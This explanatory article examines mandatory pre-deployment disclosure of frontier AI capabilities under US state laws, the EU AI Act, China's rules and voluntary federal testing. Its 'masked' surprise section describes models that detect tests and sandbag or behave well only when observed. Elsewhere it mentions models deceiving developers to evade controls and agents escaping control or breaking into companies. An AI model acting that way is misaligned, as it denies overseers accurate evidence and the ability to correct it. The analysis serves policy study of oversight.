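# Mandatory pre-deployment disclosure of AI model capabilities to outside evaluators

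## What is disclosed, to whom, and what counts as a surprise

Mandatory pre-deployment disclosure is a legal duty on the developer of an advanced AI model to show outsiders, before releasing the model, what it can do and what the developer's own tests found. The duty concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which lawmakers often identify by the amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The most important outsiders here are outside evaluators, people or bodies that the developer does not employ and that test the model themselves or check the developer's evidence.

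The case for mandatory disclosure starts from the fact that a developer is the first to learn what its model can do, and everyone else depends on what it chooses to tell them. A law can remove that choice. It is harder to say how much this improves safety, because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and it may overestimate how well it understands its model.

### Disclosure, testing and approval

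Disclosure means handing over evidence that already exists, testing produces new evidence, and approval is permission to release the model. People often conflate the three in public debate, but a law can require any one of them without the others.

New York's act is close to pure disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, but nobody has to read the report or agree with it before the model is released.

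The agreements that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 provided for testing but did not require the institute's approval before release. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies could ignore these suggestions. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements had no legal force.

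So far, requirements for government approval before release appear mainly in bills. Stan (2026) reported on one draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Another bill, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's (NSA) recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

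The US executive order of October 2023 shows how the difference between disclosure and testing matters in practice. Until federal guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on a list of dangers (Federal Register, 2023), so a company that had run no such tests had no such results to report.

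### What a test can be a test of

A capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, and a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted in a given setting. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the two separately. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the Code counts offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent as propensities. A model's ability to write a working attack on a hospital's server when a tester asks for one is a capability, while a tendency to attack the server when a user asks it only to check a backup is a propensity.

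Developers respond differently to what a model can do and what it tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual pattern: if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer restricts what the public can make it do, whereas if a model lies or does things nobody assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Evidence about one also doesn't settle the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that we learn little about when a system will attempt a task from proof that it can complete it. A model may also behave well through thousands of test conversations and still have a dangerous skill that no tester called on.

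Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full capability through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability measured in a test and what the model can do with proper elicitation.

Safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring also affect what evaluators learn, because they restrict what users can get from a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards restricted access to any such capability without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment in two stages, one for capabilities and one for mitigations.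 Testing with the safeguards switched on is useful because it shows roughly what an ordinary user could extract, but it can hide how capable the underlying model is.

The version of the model the evaluator gets also matters. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator a checkpoint on the first of the month, trains for two more weeks and releases the result. The evaluator's report then describes a model that no customer will use, and which may or may not be much the same as the released version.

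"Before deployment" usually means before release to people outside the company. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for a while (internal deployment), for example in research on the next model. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between the end of training and the use of an advanced model for such research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for highly capable models. OpenAI's safety policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires the company to have safeguards in place during development for models at its highest level of danger, Critical, whether or not it ever plans to release them.

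### Who the outside evaluators are

Some outside evaluators are government institutes. The US AI Safety Institute was one, and its British counterpart is now called the AI Security Institute. Since November 2024, ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have belonged to a network that works on shared measurement methods, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the House bill on NSA review, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace an official review.

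Others are specialised non-profits. SecureBio tests what models know about biology. METR evaluates models and publishes on developers' safety policies. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access to their products and some free computing power.

Some outside evaluators are paid firms. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would work as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the developer's offices and systems with access close to an employee's. More contracts of some kind seem likely. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement in which six large American technology companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. However, an auditor may get much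 less access than Accenture and may spend its time on paperwork.

### The chain from developer to decision

For disclosure to prevent harm, the developer must look for the danger and report what it found, the evaluator must then check the report and test the model, and finally someone who can act must do so.

To disclose that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer first has to run a cyber test hard enough to reveal the skill. Only seven of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 contained an intention to elicit a model's full capability. The developer then has to report the result in enough detail for a reader to judge it. Companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, but NPR found that they can give little detail about how they reached their results.

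Next the evaluator has to check whether the developer's figure is too low, which takes access and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get little of either. Many can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they have only days for the work when they could use weeks.

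Last, someone needs the power and the will to act on the finding. This may be the developer's management or, in Europe, the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If nobody has that power, even an excellent evaluation only informs people.

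### Four kinds of surprise

A surprise here is a dangerous capability or behaviour that the people who relied on the pre-release evidence did not expect. Surprises arise in different ways, each involving a failure at a different step in the disclosure process.

| Kind | What happened | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withheld | The developer knew of the danger and did not tell | Reporting |
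| 2. Missed | Someone could have found the danger, but nobody looked hard enough | The developer's looking, then the evaluator's probing |
| 3. Out of scope | The danger arose outside what anyone tested, either earlier in development or later in use | Looking and probing stop short of the danger, so action comes too late or never |
| 4. Masked | The model behaved differently under test | Looking and probing both take place and yield false evidence |

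*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines $K_{relevant}$ as all the capabilities and behaviours that matter in the settings under assessment, and $K_{assessed}$ as those that evaluation has adequately characterised. Anything in the first set but not the second is a possible surprise. This includes missed, out-of-scope and masked dangers. It excludes withheld dangers, which the developer has assessed and only outsiders are unaware of.

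The withheld kind is therefore the natural target of a disclosure law, because the developer already has the evidence and a legal duty backed by a penalty gives it a reason to share it. If a developer deliberately never ran the test, the case counts as "missed", even if its motives were bad, because it has no result to disclose.

Charnock and colleagues call a dangerous capability that escapes detection a "false negative" and argue that deeper access would reduce the number of them. Testing time also matters. Before OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, SecureBio agreed to five business days of testing and got four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard stating that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio may have missed nothing, but a clean result after four days is weaker evidence than one after twenty, and readers can't tell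 from the result alone how long the testing lasted.

Even a diligent evaluator with plenty of time can miss dangers outside the evaluation's scope. A customer may connect the model to tools or give it permissions that no tester tried, so the risk can rise without any change in the model. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluation becomes less reliable as it moves from a model to a system and then to several agents working together. A model could also cause unexpected harm inside the company during training, before a duty to disclose at release takes effect.

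Missed and out-of-scope dangers are not always easy to tell apart, because one can describe almost any untested setting as a failure to look. A workable rule is that a danger was missed if more effort on the same tests would have exposed it, and out of scope if it depended on a moment, tool or permission that the tests left out.

Masked dangers are the strangest of the four, because they can go unnoticed even when everyone involved has been honest and thorough. A model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may hide a capability by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), or hide a propensity by behaving well while observed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has written that models are now so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the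 models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. This is reassuring about motive, but a model can behave better in a test than outside one without having a long-term goal.

An incident can be of more than one kind. If a developer sees a weak warning sign, does not follow it up and leaves it out of the report, the danger is partly withheld and partly missed.

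### From the 2023 reporting duty to the calls for compulsion

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, created a federal disclosure duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their red-team results, including those on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also made voluntary commitments while the order was in force. Sixteen promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements that August.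 President Trump ended the duty to report when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

Federal policy has stayed voluntary since then, but in 2026 the debate moved towards mandatory rules. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. That same month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so it was willing to compel a developer even while its review scheme remained optional. After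 a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, members of Congress proposed mandatory reviews. On 30 November Amodei called for compulsory testing by state agencies or licensed third parties, arguing that the public is at risk if even one company retreats from its voluntary promises. Trump has countered that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November. The binding duties are in state law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the American rules, and California's are already in force.

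## What the law already requires developers to hand over

A developer can hand over evidence by publishing a report, filing one with an official, or giving an evaluator the model to test. For a model about to go on sale, the three American state laws require only a published report. The European Union also requires a confidential filing and lets its regulator demand the model itself. American evaluators often get the model before release, but only because the companies agree to it.

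California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York followed with the amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois came third when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the text. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI are older and work differently.

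| Regime | What triggers the duty | What the developer hands over | Who receives it | By when | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation on request; a Model Report under the Code; the model itself on request | The European Commission's AI Office | Model Report by market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; the rest by the date in the request | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
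| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries and incidents | Report by release; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
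| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The public; the state emergency agency and attorney general; the auditor | As in New York; audit report out within 30 days of receipt | As in New York |
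| China, generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and an algorithm filing | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| US agreements with CAISI (voluntary) | The company's consent | The model, often with reduced safeguards | CAISI, a federal testing centre | Before and after release | Nothing |
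| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | A finding that the model's cyber skills pass a classified threshold | The model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Nothing |

### A report, a filing and the model itself

If a large developer's own test shows that its new model broke into a well-defended company network in three of ten attempts, California requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. The developer could probably satisfy the law with a few sentences saying that it tested offensive cyber skills and that the model stayed below the company's own danger threshold. Readers would learn little about how hard the test was or how close the model came to the threshold.

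A European official who receives the full Model Report is better placed, because the developer has to explain how it ran the test and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The official may notice that ten attempts were too few or that the model had poor tools, but is still reading about a test that somebody else designed. An evaluator with the model can run a hundred attempts with better tools and may find a higher success rate. Giving an evaluator the model is the only one of the three ways of handing over evidence that can reveal a danger the developer missed.

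Publication and filing help mainly with dangers that the developer already knows about and might otherwise withhold.

### One template in three states

The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". All three count computation from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and divide developers into two groups. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

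A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also publish a transparency report, but it only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these required items concerns the model's dangers. The main penalty clauses in all three states also name only large developers, so a smaller company that doesn't publish the report seems to face no fine under them.

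Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their own safety policy. A developer that used no outside evaluators can still comply by saying so.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model's tendency to break into small firms' servers and do a few million dollars of damage each time could fall outside the definition.

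The developer also decides what counts as a proper assessment. Each large developer must write and publish a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework in the laws, describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them and uses third parties. The summaries cover the assessments carried out under that policy. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". New York's wording is a little stronger. Developers there must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while Californian developers must describe how they "approach" it. That gives New York's regulator a stronger basis for challenging a vague policy, but it still doesn't set a minimum test.

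A large developer can be fined for breaking its own policy. It can also be fined for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The risk of a fine gives developers some reason to promise little, because a policy that commits them to full elicitation and four weeks of outside testing creates more ways to break the law than one that commits them to "appropriate" testing.

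Developers may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. California's law does not entitle any official to see the full version routinely. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but only after something had aroused suspicion.

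In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The statute clearly provides for the companies' part, but it provides for little verification before a model is released, because no official has a duty to read the report or a right to test the model. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and call the law a first step.

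### What the states receive in confidence

The state laws do go beyond publication in two places, neither of which depends on a release.

Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries can cover models that the transparency reports miss. All three laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a model used only by the developer's own staff doesn't require a transparency report. A preview for a few chosen customers would seem to require one, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California the developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

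At the current pace of development, three months is long enough for a developer to begin using a new model in January and release it before filing its summary at the end of March. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and outside researchers cannot check them against the published report.

The other confidential duty is to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred. All three allow 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most incidents count only if someone has already been harmed. For example, the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The one clause that could give early warning covers a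 model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report every successful red-team exercise. But it means the state may learn of the clearest pre-release evidence of deception only through the developer's own summary.

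Information can also come from employees. California and Illinois forbid developers to prevent or punish certain disclosures to the authorities by staff responsible for managing these risks. The protection covers disclosures about a breach of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent section. When a company leaves a known danger out of its report, a protected employee may well be a better safeguard than the report.

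Unlike California, New York also requires a large developer to file a statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, but nothing about the model. Illinois copied this requirement but makes developers renew the statement every year, instead of every two years as in New York. New York's new office can also write rules, and the act provides for it to consider further reporting requirements, so the state may come to require more disclosure without a new statute.

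### What the Illinois auditor checks

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a developer to give an outsider access. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so compulsory audits are less divisive than the national debate suggests.

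The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety policies and disclosure. This includes reading the unredacted versions of published documents and assessing internal controls, such as whether the people in charge of safety have any real authority. It doesn't include testing the model. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These arguably sometimes include the model, but the developer would have a good counterargument, because an auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised without running any of its own.

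Even so, the audit fills a gap in California's scheme. If a company writes in its transparency report that it tested for biological weapons skills but it abandoned the test halfway, an auditor could find out from the unredacted internal records. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which will slow the work, but the audit can still be useful.

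The audit is annual and not tied to releases, so a company could launch a model in February and have its auditor review the paperwork in December. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the full evidence.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reads most of the Illinois act as taking effect on 1 January 2027, with the duties on safety policies and audits starting later. That fits the text, which gives no separate date for the clause on transparency reports. But in those reports large developers must summarise assessments made under their safety policies, and Illinois does not require the policies until 2028. For a year, the state may get little that companies don't already publish for California.

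### The European Model Report

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The notice can therefore be due during training, well before the developer has set a launch date.

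Article 53 of the act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and evaluation results, and to provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, test them with deliberate attacks and document the results, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Unlike the American state laws, European law requires developers to test as well as disclose, so a developer that ran no tests has broken the law even if it has nothing to disclose.

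Those articles are short, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office describing the model's capabilities and propensities, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. The report has to include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the evaluations, which let a reader check whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or a badly built test. The developer also has to justify its decision to go ahead and explain what would make that justification fail.

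The AI Office is supposed to have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it hands over an interim report. Even the more demanding European regime therefore doesn't make developers wait between submitting the report and releasing the model. The Office could receive several hundred pages on launch day, or up to three weeks later.

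The public may see less under the Code than in California, because developers publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office gets a fuller document than any American state, and outside researchers depend on the office to review it well.

A developer that follows the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, as a modest update to an existing model might be. It can also skip them if it looked early and properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The Model Report must include any reports from the outside evaluators, or explain why nobody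 outside tested the model.

Both exceptions are reasonable but open to abuse. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether its new model is similar enough to the old one, and that judgement is least reliable when a capability has jumped unexpectedly. A shortage of evaluators could also make the second exception routine. There is also disagreement about how much access evaluators need once they are hired.

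The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does, but it has made no specific promise to commission outside tests or submit a Model Report in the Code's form.

### When Brussels can demand the model

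Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer has complied (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

Article 92 gives the AI Office a stronger power: it can evaluate a model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. According to the extract in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, each request must state its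 legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access.

No American state has a comparable power. Article 92 lets the office investigate a model, but it doesn't require an evaluation of every new one. The grounds for an investigation, incomplete documentation or a suspected risk, will more often appear after launch than before. The office has little reason to investigate a model with a dangerous capability if nobody has noticed the capability and the developer's Model Report looks complete.

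The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Its most visible work so far has been on procedure, including an implementing regulation that governs evaluations under Article 92 and proceedings that could lead to fines. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, access under the draft could include internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Weights would let experts retrain a model or remove its safeguards, which they can't do with an ordinary customer's account.

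As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a developer under these powers or formally ordered one to open up a model. A few months is too short to conclude much from that, and the Commission can request documents without publicity. The potential fines are at least proportionate to the size of the companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about half an hour's revenue.

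### China's filing before public launch

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

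China's measures set no computing threshold for filing, so even a small chatbot that gives the public advice on tenancy law may need to file. They exclude research and development that is not offered to the public, so a frontier model used only by its developer's researchers does not need a filing. Providers who break the rules can face penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws, or warnings and an order to suspend the service.

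Of the binding regimes, China's is in practice the closest to pre-release approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects. No American state questions models before launch, and the EU does not do so routinely. But the Chinese officials are mostly checking for restricted content rather than dangerous capabilities. Carvao describes the system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions. A model could answer questions about Chinese politics impeccably and still be capable of taking over a power grid, and testing its political answers gives almost no information about that capability.

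China's example therefore shows that a government can require companies to go through an official check before launch and still have a large AI industry, but it doesn't prove that mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities already works anywhere.

### What American companies hand over voluntarily

The US government gets more from voluntary arrangements than any state gets from its law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Carvao. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models since 2024. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used.

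The Next Web reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so that its staff can test for capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These versions show more of a model's underlying capability than customers can see. In earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI found vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed.

The weakness of this voluntary scheme is that companies can leave at any time. The Next Web points out that a company which discovers a dangerous capability could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. CAISI can't compel disclosure or delay a launch, and it has fewer than 200 staff. Refusing would have political consequences, possibly serious ones, given how the federal government has treated companies that displeased it. But a developer is most tempted to withdraw when it has something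 to hide, so the scheme is weakest in those cases.

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, created a second voluntary route. The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

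The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An agency could get the full 30 days or only a weekend, depending on what the developer offers. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be "covered". The order doesn't specify what should happen if the examination goes badly, and one clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

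Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the government had finished the framework by its deadline. Participation remained optional, and AI agents had by then broken into real companies.

Some of the resistance to making such access compulsory is about speed. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that reviews could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was less worried and wanted reviews to take a few days or weeks. The 30-day ceiling is roughly within that range, so it may be easier to settle how long a review can take than whether a company can refuse one. Several bills in Congress would settle whether companies can refuse, but none is law.

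### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, the First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have it too. A law that makes a developer publish its views on how its product might kill people is therefore open to challenge. Compulsory publication doesn't have this legal problem in Europe or China.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services in their advertising, if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Later courts have extended this lenient test to other state interests. A requirement to disclose a model's release date and supported languages would surely pass. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to classify because it contains both test results, which are facts,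 and a judgement about what they mean, which people in the field strongly dispute.

The most relevant precedents come from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The state would have published those reports. Lawmakers could respond by having AI developers file their assessments confidentially, as they already do with internal-use summaries.

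Keeping a filing confidential doesn't automatically make it constitutional for the state to require a company to write down a contested opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a law that required online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children and give them to the attorney general on request. The law kept the assessments confidential, but the court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it compelled companies to form and record opinions about harmful content.

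Developers should be careful about reading too much into that case. The court was troubled that California had recruited companies to judge which lawful speech children should see, and testing whether a model can write a working exploit has little to do with censorship. An older case also supports requiring confidential factual filings. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to disclosing its holdings to the financial regulator, but did not decide whether the regulator could publish them.

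The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a duty to publish opinions about risk, which is the form of disclosure the American states have chosen. It is much weaker against a duty to file scores, methods and transcripts with an official who keeps them confidential. It hardly applies to a duty to let an evaluator run the model, because the developer doesn't have to make any statement. But a company that wanted to resist compulsory access would certainly raise other constitutional questions, about searches and about trade secrets as property.

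## Why developers may withhold evidence, or avoid producing it

A developer with bad test results can keep quiet with fairly little harm to itself if outsiders don't know that it ran the tests, as is often the case with AI. A law that forces it to disclose its results may then give it a reason not to test at all. If everyone knew that developers had run the tests, a well-known result in economics predicts that they would publish the results voluntarily, and the state would not need to require it. Customers would take silence as a sign of bad news, so nearly every developer would do better to publish.

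### The unravelling result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the idea with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the law forbids lying but allows silence. If the seller says "at least six", buyers will pay for only six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". They assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a decision-maker.

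Suppose four developers have each tested a new model and know the chance that it will cause its customers a serious accident within a year. The chances are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Customers know these four figures but not which developer has which, and they pay less for a riskier model. If no developer publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 25%, for each. The developers at 10% and 20% gain by publishing, so they publish. Customers can then work out that the other two average 35%, so the developer at 30% also gains by publishing. Only the developer at 40% stays silent, and customers can infer its figure anyway.

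Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman showed that it works even for a monopolist that will never meet the same customers again, so it doesn't depend on competition or reputation. He concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the government has no need to require it. He also thought broad disclosure laws could do harm, because a seller who fears lawsuits hands over an enormous amount of material, much of it irrelevant, and buyers then struggle to find the facts that matter. But he urged "extreme caution" about this policy conclusion, because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

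If an AI developer states in a safety report only that its model stayed below the company's danger threshold for cyberattacks, a sceptical reader should assume that it stayed just below, because a developer with a comfortable margin would probably have given the figure.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

Unravelling requires statements that the audience can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon is more like the doctor's, because its reliability depends on how hard the testers tried. Grossman argued that sellers who cannot prove their quality can offer a full warranty instead, and that buyers would take anything less as a sign of low quality. But an AI developer could hardly offer a credible warranty against a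 catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth.

Even a developer with good results may have a legitimate reason to keep them private. Detailed results from a cyber test, for example, could help rivals copy the developer's methods or help attackers find the model's most useful skills.

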